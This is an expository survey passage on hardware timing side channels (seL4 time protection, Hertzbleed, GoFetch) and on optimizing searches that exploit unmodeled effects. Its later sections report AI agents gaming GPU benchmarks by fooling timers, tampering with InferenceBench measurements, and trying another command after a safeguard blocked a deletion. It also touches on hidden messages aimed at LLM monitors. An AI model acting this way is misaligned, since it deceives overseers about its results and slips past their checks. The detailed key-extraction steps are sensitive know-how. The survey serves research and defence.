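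Other teams are investigating whether real systems meet these requirements. Trustworthy Systems reports that the Munich company PlanV will formally verify the hardware that implements `fence.t`. *Resurrecting seL4’s WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues, 2026) describes an effort to recalculate seL4's worst-case execution times.

Formalizing the mechanisms exposed a flaw that the measurements had not. In step 4 of the domain switch, the kernel reads its shared data to put the cache into a predictable state. Buckley and colleagues realized that ordinary reads can't guarantee this unless one knows exactly how the cache chooses lines to evict. In their RISC-V version of seL4, they found that the kernels need to share almost nothing except a link to the next domain in the schedule, which the kernel always accesses in the same way. When they repeated the test for leaks through kernel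 code on this version, the channel carried 9.6 millibits with a shared kernel and 0.1 millibits, equal to M₀, with separate kernels.

### The state of the proof in September 2026

The 2023 theorem is conditional, and nobody has yet proved that seL4 meets its conditions. Work stopped when a research grant ran out and resumed in January 2025 with German government funding. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, reported on progress at a conference in September 2026:

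| Part of the work | Status |
|---|---|
| Definition of time protection and conditional theorem | Done in 2023 |
| Proof that seL4's abstract specification meets the conditions | In progress |
| Proof that refinement carries the result to the C code | In progress |
| Safe communication between domains | Implementation in progress, proof still to come |

The original plan was to add TA to seL4's abstract specification and update it whenever the kernel accessed an object. But many of seL4's existing proofs rely on certain kernel functions changing nothing, and once TA was added, even a function that only read memory changed TA. After the team repaired some of the affected proofs, more than 685 breakages remained in the proofs about invariants, access control and information flow. The executable specification and the C code also access addresses that the abstract specification doesn't mention,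 so more breakages would have followed.

Under the revised plan, TA is a fixed set, and the team aims to prove as an invariant that the kernel's references to objects never point outside it. Reading an object no longer changes anything in the specification, which removes the main cause of the breakages. In the C code, a check accompanies memory accesses, and the team has to prove that these checks succeed whenever the invariant holds.

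The current proof effort covers only domains that never communicate. Allowing information to flow in only one direction is difficult because reading shared memory can send a signal. Suppose domain A may send data to domain B, but not the reverse. When B reads a page that A has written, it can evict other lines of that page from the L2 cache, and A can detect this by timing its own accesses.

Varun Sethu, a student in the group, tested several solutions on seL4. Copying the data between separate pages during a domain switch closed the channel but added 19% to 34% overhead per page. Reserving colors for shared memory wasted cache space, because a typical Arm board has only 16 colors. Reading the shared part of the cache to reset it did not stop leaks for larger buffers. The team now uses a RISC-V platform called Cheshire, where the kernel can partition the last-level cache and flush each partition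 separately. The team is adding padding to hide how long these flushes take.

The theorem also assumes a single core that runs one hardware thread, because the verification of seL4 on multiple cores is unfinished. Even a multicore proof would have to exclude some channels on current hardware. Two programs on different cores can communicate if one uses up memory bandwidth and the other measures how much is left. Coloring doesn't prevent this. Intel's limits on each core's bandwidth are only approximate, and Ge and colleagues considered them insufficient to close the channel. Their solution for confining malicious programs was to let only one domain run at a time across all cores.

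## Leaks found outside the extended specifications

Leakage contracts and time protection both depend on assumptions about what affects timing and what an attacker can measure. Since 2022, researchers have extracted keys from programs that followed the constant-time rule, because some of these assumptions were false.

### Hertzbleed: a clock whose speed depends on the data

A constant-time program is meant to take the same number of clock cycles whatever its secrets are. But a cycle doesn't always last equally long, because modern processors change their clock frequency to stay within limits on power and temperature. In 2022, Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, in *Hertzbleed*, used this to steal keys over a network. The leak arises in four steps:

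1. On Intel chips, power use rises with the number of 1s in a value and with the number of bits that change from one value to the next.
2. Under a heavy load, the processor reaches its power limit and lowers its frequency.
3. It then alternates between neighboring frequencies, 100 MHz apart, and spends more time at the lower one if the data need more power.
4. A program that takes N cycles at frequency f takes N/f seconds, so it finishes later at the lower frequency.

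To test this, the researchers ran the same shift instruction on all cores of an Intel Core i7-9700, with inputs containing 16, 32 or 48 ones. The processor alternated between 4.3 and 4.4 GHz with all three inputs, but stayed longer at 4.3 GHz when the input had more ones.

The frequency reflects average power use over millions of cycles, so one key bit normally has no visible effect. Wang and colleagues found a way to amplify it in SIKE, then a candidate for encryption that resists quantum computers. A SIKE server works through its 378-bit secret key one bit at a time, adding points on an elliptic curve that the client has supplied. The code stores a point's x-coordinate as a pair (X : Z), where x = X/Z. To add U = (a : b) and V = (c : d), it also uses their difference W = (e : f). The sum is

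X = 4f(ac − bd)²

Z = 4e(ad − bc)²

These formulas fail if W is the point with x = 0, stored as (0 : 1). Then e = 0, so Z = 0. If two points differ by W, (a : b) is a multiple of (d : c), so ac = bd and X = 0. The result, (0 : 0), doesn't represent any point. If it enters another addition, the formulas give (0 : 0) again, so the server keeps calculating with zeros.

An attacker who knows the lowest bits of the key can choose points that trigger this failure only if the next bit differs from the last known one. When the bits differ, the server uses less power and finishes sooner. The attacker sent 300 identical requests at once to a server running Cloudflare's CIRCL library and timed the last reply. A time of 660.2 milliseconds or less meant that the bits differed, and 662.5 or more meant that they were the same. The attacker repeated this 400 times per bit and used the median, then found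 the last 14 bits by trying every combination. Recovering the full key took 36 hours with CIRCL and 89 hours with Microsoft's PQCrypto-SIDH library.

The attack doesn't contradict SIKE's security proof. The server's final check rejects all of the attacker's messages, but by then the running time has revealed the bit.

The false assumption was that equal numbers of cycles take equal time. Models that measure time only in cycles, including the one in Lau and colleagues' processor proof, cannot represent two runs that have the same cycle count but take different amounts of time.

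Cloudflare and Microsoft now reject such points before using them, which slows Cloudflare's library by 5% and Microsoft's by 11%. Mathematical attacks have since made SIKE obsolete, but the researchers' website, *Hertzbleed Attack*, describes later attacks on other encryption schemes and on Chrome, where a malicious page could use the leak to read pixels from another site.

Intel listed all its processors as affected by Hertzbleed and published guidance for programmers instead of a patch. Intel's *Mitigation for Frequency Throttling Side-Channel Attack* describes random noise that one of the company's cryptographic libraries adds to AES. According to Red Hat, the problem is intrinsic to the processors, and neither the operating system nor microcode can fix it. The researchers say on their website that Hertzbleed is not a bug, because the frequency changes are deliberate. The site's latest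 dated update, from May 2023, mentions no plans by Intel or AMD for microcode patches.

Turning off Turbo Boost, which lets the processor exceed its base frequency, stopped the leak in the researchers' tests, but it also makes the processor much slower. In a statement reproduced by HKCERT, Intel said the leak can occur even with Turbo Boost off, because it is caused by reaching a power or current limit. At Intel, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues studied the same effect in *Frequency Throttling Side-Channel Attack* (2022). Wang and colleagues report that Liu's team extracted AES keys after using administrator rights to lower the power limits.

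### Power, radio waves and sound

Kocher publicly described attacks based on power use in 1998, and for years they mostly required a probe attached to a smart card. Researchers have also recovered keys from electromagnetic emissions, including with a cheap radio near a PC, and from the sound a computer makes. The constant-time rule does not cover power use, electromagnetic emissions or sound, so these attacks show that the model is incomplete but do not prove it false.

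Some processors later let software read their power use, which allowed attacks without a probe. Linux restricted access to these meters in 2020. Wang and colleagues point out that this seemed to leave only physical attacks, until Hertzbleed showed that an attacker could use timing measurements instead of power readings.

Removing the leak at its source is hard. Completely separating power use from secrets would require something like fully homomorphic encryption, in which a computer calculates on encrypted data without decrypting it. Masking is more feasible, but masked programs can still leak in practice.

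### GoFetch: data that the processor treats as addresses

An ordinary prefetcher uses the addresses a program has already accessed to decide what to load into the cache, so it doesn't reveal secrets that don't affect those addresses. Apple's M-series chips also have a data memory-dependent prefetcher. When a line enters the fastest cache, this prefetcher checks the line for values that resemble memory addresses and loads whatever is stored at those addresses. This speeds up programs that follow chains of pointers.

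An earlier study had concluded that this happens only when a program works through an array of pointers and follows them, which constant-time code rarely does. *GoFetch* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that a single load is enough.

Their simplest target was a constant-time swap, which exchanges two arrays, a and b, if a secret bit is 1. It uses masks, so it executes the same instructions and accesses the same addresses in either case. The attack works as follows:

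1. The attacker sends the victim input that fills b with a number that is also a valid address in the victim's memory.
2. The victim runs the swap. The number moves to a if the secret bit is 1 and stays in b otherwise.
3. Meanwhile, the attacker keeps evicting a from the cache, so the victim has to load it again and the prefetcher examines it.
4. If a now contains the number, the prefetcher loads the line at that address. The attacker detects this with Prime+Probe.

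Chen and colleagues used the same idea against RSA decryption in the Go programming language. The secret key includes a prime p, and the program begins by calculating c mod p. The attacker supplies c and places an address in its lowest bits. If c is less than p, c mod p equals c, so the result still contains the address and the prefetcher uses it. Otherwise the result is a different number, which almost certainly doesn't contain the address.

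Each attempt therefore reveals whether c is less than p. If p were 13, or 1101 in binary, an attacker could try 8 (1000) and 12 (1100), find that both are smaller than p, and conclude that the first two bits are 1. Trying 14 (1110) would show that the third bit is 0. After finding 560 of the real p's roughly 1,024 bits this way, the attacker can calculate the rest with a known mathematical method.

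The team extracted keys from four constant-time programs on an Apple M1:

| Program | Time spent attacking the victim | Calculation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 in Go | 49 minutes | Almost none |
| Diffie-Hellman key exchange in OpenSSL | 2.3 hours | Almost none |
| Kyber-512 | 59 minutes | 4.8 hours |
| Dilithium-2 signatures in CIRCL | 9.9 hours | 4.6 hours |

The last attack also required collecting four billion signatures beforehand, which the table doesn't include.

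The constant-time model assumes that a load reveals its address but not the value it returns. This assumption is false on the M1 for any value that resembles an address, so the chip violates the constant-time contract even if the programmer follows every rule.

Chen and colleagues reported the leak to Apple in December 2023. An Apple spokesperson referred TechTarget to the chips' setting for data-independent timing. *GoFetch*, the researchers' website, reports that this setting disables the prefetcher on the M3 but not on the M1 or M2. A developer, Hector Martin, found another control bit that disables it on the M1 and M2, but using that bit required kernel support that macOS lacked in April 2024. The website's updates run to December 2024 and mention no fix from Apple for the older chips. Programmers can avoid the prefetcher on the M1 by running encryption on the slower efficiency cores,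 which don't have it. Some libraries now turn on data-independent timing themselves, including *constant_time_eq 0.4.3*, which compares secret values, according to its documentation on Docs.rs.

The Go team rated the problem low severity. OpenSSL said that attacks by a program on the same machine fall outside its threat model, and Brumley's *SoK* shows that this was still OpenSSL's policy in June 2026.

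Intel's 13th-generation processors have a similar prefetcher, but its stricter conditions prevented these attacks. The team later found a way to leak information through it even when the values are not valid addresses. Intel's timing setting can disable the prefetcher.

### Standards that require a leak

Constant-time proofs usually cover the encryption routine, but the programs around it also handle secrets. According to Brumley, some standards require operations on secrets that are very difficult to perform in constant time. The SSH standard, for example, requires programs to remove unnecessary zero bytes from the start of a shared secret, so the amount of data they process next depends on the secret. Older versions of TLS, which secures web traffic, had a similar rule for some key exchanges. The Raccoon attack exploited this rule in several libraries that shared no code, because the functional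 specification they all followed required the step that leaked.

In 2026 Brumley found another problem, in how libraries load elliptic-curve private keys. The standards require a fixed length, such as 32 bytes for the widely used P-256 curve, with zeros in front if the number is small. But OpenSSL and BoringSSL, Google's version of OpenSSL, also accept shorter encodings, and Brumley confirmed that loading keys leaks information in both. BoringSSL's rules make an exception for variable-length inputs, on the assumption that the length of a secret reveals nothing important. This is false if a program omits the leading zeros, because a shorter key must be a smaller number. About one random key in 256 starts with a zero byte. BoringSSL's leak was several orders of magnitude stronger per measurement than OpenSSL's, although its threat model is stricter.

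Old mistakes also recur. A 2026 vulnerability report for RustCrypto's implementation of the signature scheme ML-DSA concerns the same kind of variable-time division that made KyberSlash possible.

### Testing programs against processors that don't exist yet

Researchers can also look for false assumptions before anyone builds the hardware. *Testing Side-channel Security of Cryptographic Implementations against Future Microarchitectures* (Barthe, Böhme and colleagues, 2024) presents 18 models of what processor features might reveal, some covering existing features such as caches and others covering optimizations that had only been proposed. Combining each with six assumptions about speculation gives 108 leakage models.

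They simulated 25 implementations of eight cryptographic algorithms from five libraries. For each implementation and model, they generated up to 100 pairs of inputs that differed only in their secrets, and checked whether the model predicted different leakage. Every implementation leaked under at least some of the models, including those from libjade, which its developers had formally verified to be constant-time.

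A proposed optimization called silent stores skips writing a value to memory if the same value is already there. The constant-time swap, which programmers added to prevent leaks, writes both arrays back even when it hasn't exchanged them. With silent stores, the processor would skip those writes, and an observer who noticed would learn the secret bit. The X25519 key exchange in the libsodium library runs this swap once for each bit of the key, so the skipped writes would reveal the whole key. Two other proposed optimizations expose the same bits because the swap's mask produces zeros when there is no exchange.

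Barthe and colleagues assumed an attacker who sees every event their model predicts, while a real attacker would have only noisy measurements. A real chip might also implement an optimization differently from the model. To their knowledge, modern processors didn't yet include the optimizations in their key-recovery examples. Their results therefore show that the security of existing programs depends on chip designers not adopting certain optimizations, but not how easily attackers could exploit those optimizations.

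Such warnings have been right before. A 2021 study analyzed the risks of data memory-dependent prefetchers before researchers had found one in a commercial chip, and three years later the GoFetch attack exploited one.

### Is there an end to the series?

One reading of these cases is that an extended specification will still leave some leaks outside it. A model lists what an attacker can observe, but a physical machine always has other properties that vary with its data. On this view, every new model will eventually fail, including those with proofs about real circuits.

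On the more optimistic reading, a proof about a circuit is different from a list of known attacks. Lau and colleagues write that their proof rules out known and unknown timing channels for constant-time programs, though only for the observer in their model. If this reading is right, any leak from a chip with such a proof will involve either something that observer can't see or a false assumption about a part outside the proof.

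None of the cases tests this prediction directly, because nobody had proved a leakage contract for the processors involved. But one can ask whether a proof would have exposed each leak:

- **GoFetch:** An observer who counts cycles can detect the prefetcher's effects, so a proof of the constant-time contract for the whole chip should fail. Lau and colleagues' existing proof would not be enough, because it assumes that memory response times don't depend on the stored data.
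- **Hertzbleed:** No proof that measures time only in cycles can expose this leak. The model would have to include how long each cycle lasts, or the processor would have to keep its frequency independent of secrets.
- **Key loading:** A proof about the processor wouldn't help, because the leak is in the software. A check of the whole program could find it, but only if it treated the key's length as secret.

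The pessimistic reading is persuasive about observers because a proof can't cover every instrument an attacker might use. Hertzbleed shows that leaving one out can be riskier than it seems. Excluding power use is reasonable if attackers need physical access to measure it, but not if it also affects running time, which a remote attacker can measure. To exclude a quantity safely, one has to show that it doesn't affect anything the observer can measure.

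The optimistic reading is more persuasive about mechanisms. Spectre, its successors and GoFetch exploited different parts of the processor, but most of these attacks ended by timing memory accesses. A proof that covered the caches and prefetchers and assumed an observer with a cycle counter could exclude such leaks, even if nobody had thought of them yet. The clearest evidence against this reading would be a leak that such an observer could see on a fully verified chip when all the proof's assumptions were true. That would mean the proof or the tools that checked it contained an error.

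## What optimizing searches have done with effects their designers did not model

The people who found Hertzbleed and GoFetch were looking for leaks. Automated searches have also used effects that their designers did not model, usually while working on tasks unrelated to secrets. This happened in experiments with electronic circuits in the 1990s, and it now happens regularly when AI systems try to make programs run faster.

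### A circuit that depended on unconnected cells

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) let an evolutionary algorithm design a circuit on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with logic cells that software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using 100 cells, with no clock and no parts outside the chip, which many people thought was impossible. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of either tone lasts tens of thousands of times longer.

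A string of 1,800 bits described each design, and the algorithm started with 50 random strings. In each generation, it loaded every design onto the chip and measured the output during five half-second bursts of each tone. It then produced 50 new designs, mostly by combining and randomly changing those with the best scores. If iₜ is the output voltage added up over burst t, the score was

fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ Σ iₜ (1 kHz bursts) − k₂ Σ iₜ (10 kHz bursts) |.

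Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that just copied its input to its output would score zero. The formula rewards a large difference in output between the two tones, however the circuit produces it.

After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit gave a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. The experiment ran for 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 tests, and took two to three weeks.

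To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed the outputs of cells at constant values and kept each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells were necessary, and some of them had no connection through which they could affect the circuit's output. Fixing the output of one such cell badly disrupted the circuit, even though no other cell used that output. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbors through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish the mechanism.

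A digital designer treats an FPGA as logic functions joined by wires. That description omits coupling between unconnected cells, but such coupling exists on the physical chip, where the algorithm tested every design.

The circuit also depended on the conditions of the experiment. It worked over the 10 °C range in which it had evolved, but its output became unsteady when the chip was much warmer or cooler. When Thompson loaded the design onto a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another 100 generations of evolution there restored perfect performance.

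### An oscillator that was really a radio

*The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Layzell wanted a frequency of 25 kHz from ten transistors, without the capacitors that normally set the timing. A computer tested each candidate circuit on a board of electronic switches that could connect the transistors in any combination.

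Layzell first rewarded only oscillation, but random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so the search had nothing to select. The revised score also rewarded a strong output of any kind, even noise. Ten of the 20 runs then produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

Some other circuits scored well without oscillating. On an oscilloscope, their signals were weak and changed frequency rapidly. They had apparently amplified radio waves from nearby computers, with the metal tracks on the circuit board serving as an antenna. The radio waves were steady enough during the two-millisecond test to earn a good score. In many of these circuits, the output voltage also rose when someone's hand came close.

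Even the real oscillators could depend on their surroundings. Some stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them as a path to ground and failed without it.

### A linear network that computed nonlinear functions

A neural network normally alternates linear layers, which multiply their inputs by weights and add the results, with nonlinear functions. Without those functions, a stack of linear layers is mathematically equivalent to a single linear layer. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes a network with only linear layers that could still compute nonlinear functions, because computer arithmetic isn't exactly linear.

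The network used a 32-bit number format in which the smallest normal positive number is m = 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 10⁻³⁸. In most operations, the software that ran it replaced results closer to zero than this with zero. The exact sum of 2.5m, −1.6m and m is 1.9m. If the software adds the first two numbers first, it gets 0.9m, replaces this with 0, and ends with m. If it adds the last two first, it gets −0.6m, replaces this with 0, and ends with 2.5m.

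The usual training method, backpropagation, uses the network's equations to calculate how each weight affects the error. The equations contain no rounding, so backpropagation can't exploit it. OpenAI instead used evolution strategies, which runs the network with many slightly different sets of weights and moves toward those that score better. The scores come from the computer's actual arithmetic, so they include the effects of rounding.

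On a standard set of handwritten digits, backpropagation reached 94% accuracy on the training examples and 92% on new ones. Evolution strategies reached over 99% and 96.7% with the same linear network. The researchers knew about the rounding beforehand and scaled the numbers to be small enough to trigger it, whereas Layzell's search came across its effect by accident.

### AI systems that gain speed through the timer

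Many recent cases involve AI systems that write faster routines for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI computations. Programmers call these routines kernels, but they are unrelated to operating system kernels. A test program usually compares a routine's results with those of a reference version and then times the routine.

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write GPU routines using reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. The reward was the reference version's running time divided by the new routine's. They used KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks, whose timer recorded start and end points in the GPU's main queue of work, on the assumption that all the work would go through that queue.

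A GPU can have several queues. In early training, 82 of the 250 routines put work in additional queues. The timer did not wait for these queues, so it stopped before the work was finished. The reported overall speedup was 18 times, but the computation had not become faster. Li and colleagues changed the timer to wait for every queue. With this and other repairs, the final system achieved an average speedup of 3.12 times and a median of 1.42.

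The timer had other weaknesses besides its main queue. Users on GitHub discovered that some routines returned an object that did the calculation only when the correctness check read it, after the timer had stopped. Other routines made the problem smaller, or reused an earlier answer if a new input had the same memory address. The reused answer was wrong, but occasionally close enough to pass. Li and colleagues wrote that developers cannot anticipate such exploits before training, and that detecting them often requires careful human inspection.

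Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, had AI agents optimize 235 GPU tasks at Nvidia. They rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, for gaming the evaluation. Automatic checks during the run caught some of them, and a language model that inspected the code caught others. These were the most common exploits:

| What the routine did | Share of submissions | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated with less precise numbers than the task required | 6.4% | Stricter limits on errors |
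| Replaced functions of the timer | 3.3% | Check that the timing functions are unchanged before and after the run |
| Put work in a queue the timer did not record | 2.5% | Forbid additional queues |
| Returned an answer saved during the correctness check | 1.6% | Use fresh copies of the inputs at new addresses |

Forbidding additional queues, one of the repairs, also rules out legitimate routines that use them. Lin and colleagues accepted this because most of the large tasks gain little from additional queues.

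One of their safeguards works even against unfamiliar exploits. For each task, they estimate the shortest time the hardware could need:

T = max(operations / operations per second, bytes moved / memory bandwidth).

If a routine appears to run in less than T, the estimated minimum time, either the estimate or the measurement is wrong, and the case goes to review. An exploit that reports a time of T or more would pass this test.

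*InferenceBench* (2026) gives AI agents two hours to speed up a server that runs a language model. One agent's server reported 118 million tokens (pieces of text) per second and a delay of 6.4 nanoseconds per token, which is implausible because a processor typically needs longer than that to fetch one value from main memory. The agent appears from its records to have tampered with the measurement. An integrity check flagged 11 of 180 runs (6.1%), though not necessarily all for tampering with the timer.

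Giving agents more time didn't help much. In tests that gave three Claude models up to eight hours, the two stronger models did slightly worse after the second hour, partly because more of their runs failed or were flagged for exploiting the score.

The 32.8% is a share of tasks, the 14.5% a share of individual submissions and the 6.1% a share of complete runs. Each team also looked for different exploits, so these percentages don't show whether exploitation is becoming less common.

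A small change to how software is timed can greatly reduce exploits. *PerfAgent* (2026) describes a system that speeds up existing software. If the system reported the average time over several runs, an agent could save a result during the first run and reuse it in the others. Timing only the first run reduced the number of exploits from 18 to 3. It also made the reported times noisier, but typically by less than 3%.

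Other benchmarks separate the program from whatever measures it. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests routines for Huawei's Ascend chips, keeps the measurement under the evaluator's control and rejects a run if the timer can no longer be trusted. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs each routine inside the complete AI software that would use it, with the timer in a separate process that the routine can't reach. Running the routine inside that software also makes the test more like actual use, so a good score is better evidence that the routine is useful.

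It isn't always clear what counts as an exploit. In *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), an agent studied how the test exercised a program and rewrote the program to suit it, which made it very fast in the test but not generally faster. Adapting a program to a known workload can be good engineering, though, if the program will never have another. The benchmark's criterion is whether the improvement would survive replacing the test data with equivalent data.

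Selecting for a high score doesn't always increase exploitation of the score. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), agents repeatedly rewrote the software that guides their own work, and a numerical grade determined which versions survived. On GPU tasks outside the grade, later versions exploited the score less often than earlier ones. The experiment doesn't show which changes caused the decline.

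### AutoCAT: rewarding a search for finding leaks

Unlike those systems, the reinforcement learning system in *AutoCAT* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) had the task of finding a side channel. It played a guessing game in which a victim program used a secret memory address and the learner had to guess the address.

The learner could access its own memory, see whether each access was a cache hit or a miss, let the victim run, and make a guess. In some games it could also flush cache lines. It earned 1 point for a correct guess, lost 1 for a wrong one, and lost 0.01 for each step, which encouraged short attacks. Luo and colleagues gave it no examples of attacks and no description of the cache.

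In a simulator, the learner found a working attack for each of 17 combinations of cache designs and rules. It rediscovered Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe, sometimes in a form shorter than the textbook version. On three Intel desktop processors, it found attacks for all seven cache configurations tested, with an accuracy of at least 99.3%. For five of these, Intel had not documented how the cache chooses which line to evict. Working out such a rule by hand can take 100 hours, whereas the learner needed several hours to find an attack.

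AutoCAT also exposed a gap in an earlier formal analysis. One proposed defense lets a program lock its lines in the cache so that nobody can evict them. The analysis had concluded that this was secure if attacker and victim shared no memory, but its model included only which lines were in the cache, not the information a cache uses to decide what to evict next. Luo and colleagues' simulator included that information, and in about an hour of training the learner found an attack that worked despite the locks.

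These results fall short of an attack on an actual victim. On the Intel chips, attacker and victim ran in the same process, and the learner controlled when the victim ran. People also had to interpret its findings. The learner could observe only cache hits and misses, so it could not have found a leak like Hertzbleed, which works through the clock frequency.

*Efficient RL-based Cache Vulnerability Exploration by Penalizing Useless Agent Actions* (2025) builds on AutoCAT and makes this kind of search more efficient by penalizing the learner for actions that accomplish nothing.

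### What happens to attributes that an objective omits

AutoCAT's designers put leakage into the score. A search may sacrifice something its designer cares about but left out of the score, as compilers do when they delete protective instructions to save time. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which this is certain to happen.

In their model, a state s of the world has L attributes. The designer's utility U(s), which measures how good the state is, increases with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C also increases with every attribute. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value bᵢ. The search receives a proxy objective that increases with some of the attributes but omits at least one. All these functions are continuous, and the search eventually maximizes the proxy.

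Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved two main results about such a search:

- If the state settles at some point, every omitted attribute has its lowest possible value there.
- Choose any level of utility u, however low. The search will eventually bring utility down to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every such proxy if and only if, for every u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad.

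For example, suppose a chip designer divides a budget of 10 units between speed, x, and protection against leaks, y, so x + y ≤ 10. A value of 0 for y represents an ordinary chip. The designer can add protection or, by removing safeguards that ordinary chips have, make y negative and free up resources for speed. Let the designer's utility be

U = −(2⁻ˣ + 2⁻ʸ).

The expression in parentheses is a loss, and each additional unit of an attribute halves that attribute's share of it. A low loss requires both attributes to be reasonably high, and the budget prevents either from growing without limit, so the compactness condition holds. The search's objective is speed alone. If y can't go below −3, it might proceed like this:

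| Stage | Speed x | Protection y | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| The search spends the unused budget on speed | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| It gives up the added protection | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| It removes ordinary safeguards | 13 | −3 | 8.00 |

At first the search helps the designer because it uses idle resources. It does harm once it starts taking resources from protection. The best division, with 5 units for each, has a loss of only 0.06.

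The harm depends on how far protection can fall. If y could not go below 2, the search would stop at the second row and leave the designer better off than at the start. If y could fall to −10, the loss would exceed 1,000.

The InferenceBench server that reported 118 million tokens per second resembles this example. The benchmark required at least 95% of the original model's score, or 121.6 correct answers out of 500, and the server gave 122. Its accuracy had fallen almost to the lowest value allowed, though a single case could be a coincidence.

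Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyzed remedies. One is to make the search leave omitted attributes unchanged, which would stop it at the second row. This is hard if nobody has listed those attributes. Another is to keep revising the objective. At the second row, a unit of protection is worth more to the designer than a unit of speed, so the designer could tell the search to increase protection instead. The search would then move toward 5 units of each, and the designer would have to step in again before it went too far. This works only if the search doesn't waste resources and changes things slowly enough for the designer to react. Benchmark developers do something similar when they find an exploit and add a check for it.

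The theorems concern attributes that the designer values and the search gives up. Their model doesn't represent what happened in Layzell's laboratory, where the search used radio waves that nobody valued to raise its score.

### When a search can exploit an unmodeled effect

In each case where a search used such an effect, the effect changed the score, the scores came from a system in which the effect was present, and the search tried enough candidates to find a way to use it.

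A search can use an unmodeled effect only if the effect changes the score in a way the search can follow. Thompson's earlier experiments, which checked only whether the output voltage was above or below a threshold, failed because small improvements did not raise the score. A designer can also keep an effect from improving the score. PerfAgent timed only the first run, so saving results for later runs gave no benefit. Thompson proposed testing each design on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that a design could not score well by relying on a quirk of one chip.

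OpenAI's experiment shows most clearly why feedback from the real system matters. Backpropagation and evolution strategies trained the same network on the same digits, but only evolution strategies used scores that reflected the rounding. Similarly, Layzell's oscillators did not oscillate when the researchers simulated them with all the stray capacitance they expected in the physical circuits. A search that used this simulator would not have favored those designs.

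Bird and Layzell argued that any simulator has this limit, because someone has to program in every way that the surroundings can affect a circuit. They could reproduce the circuit that relied on an oscilloscope only after adding the oscilloscope to the simulation as a resistor. AutoCAT's simulator included the eviction information that the formal analysis had omitted, so its learner could exploit it. If the simulator had also left it out, no amount of training would have revealed that attack.

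The number of candidates a search must test depends on the information available to it. Thompson's algorithm had no information about electronics and needed about 250,000 tests. Nvidia's agents made only about 17 submissions per task on average, yet they found several ways to defeat the timer. Language models are trained on large amounts of code, and some can study the test itself, as the agent in PERFOPT-Bench did, so they can work out a promising exploit before trying it. They still need a measurement to confirm that it improves the score.

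A simulator can introduce unmodeled effects of its own, because it is a program running on a physical computer. The equations of OpenAI's network were linear, for example, but the computer that evaluated them rounded small numbers to zero. A search scored by a simulator can't exploit physical effects that the simulator leaves out, but it may still exploit errors in the simulator's code or arithmetic.

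## How far a solver given only formal tasks could use side channels

Some AI safety researchers hope to limit what a powerful AI system can exploit by giving it only formally specified tasks, such as proving theorems, and withholding information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that researchers had neglected this approach.

### Tasks without models of people

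Kumar and Garrabrant use "human model" to mean any model of human preferences or thinking that an AI system uses. Suppose a system designs a mass transit network and people inspect the design before building it. If the design looks good to them, that is better evidence that it is good when the system can't predict what people approve of, because a system that can may have found a design that merely looks good. Errors in the system's code are also less dangerous if it lacks an accurate model of people, because it would need one to manipulate them.

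Kumar and Garrabrant also warned that explicit specifications usually omit things people care about, and that even tasks that seem unrelated to people leak some information about their authors. For example, a transit problem describes a network for humans to ride, and a collection of abstract puzzles reflects the interests of whoever chose them.

Both difficulties matter for side channels. If a specification omits something, the solver can choose among answers that differ in ways nobody checks. A task that leaks information about its authors also gives the solver information about the people who will read its answer.

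### What the solver is trying to achieve

A solver can be indifferent to a quantity that its specification omits and still leak information through it. For example, a compiler may delete the instruction to erase a password because this makes the program faster or smaller, not because it exposes the password. There is extensive evidence that such solvers can cause serious leaks, but they have no tendency to make a leak useful to anyone or to put a message in it.

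Other solvers, such as the evolved circuits that used stray physical effects and the GPU routines that misled their timers, are rewarded through the omitted quantity. In a purely formal task, the reward usually comes from a checker, a program that may itself contain errors. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote proof checkers and proved them correct. The project also found errors in three existing proof checkers and five solvers that could make them accept or report false results. The paper cites two earlier cases in which AI systems satisfied a program verifier by adding assumptions instead of proving what they were supposed to prove.

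Proving the checker correct helps with this problem. When the project tested its defenses with planted defects, the verified checker rejected all five false proofs. The ordinary software that enforced the project's rules had six gaps, which the agents then repaired. Philipp notes that the project's data don't show whether an agent made an honest mistake or tried to game the checks.

A solver with aims of its own could choose among acceptable answers to influence or inform someone. The evidence that solvers do this in formal tasks is much weaker than the case that they could. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues write in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that language models are beginning to show an ability to hide messages. AutoCAT found cache leaks when its designers rewarded it for finding them. Neither result shows a solver deciding by itself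 to send information through its answers.

Getting around a restriction isn't proof of such aims either. In Philipp's project, an agent doing legitimate cleanup tried to delete an old branch of the code. When a safeguard stopped it, the agent tried another command that the safeguard didn't cover, and a separate system blocked that command.

### What a program can learn about the world outside

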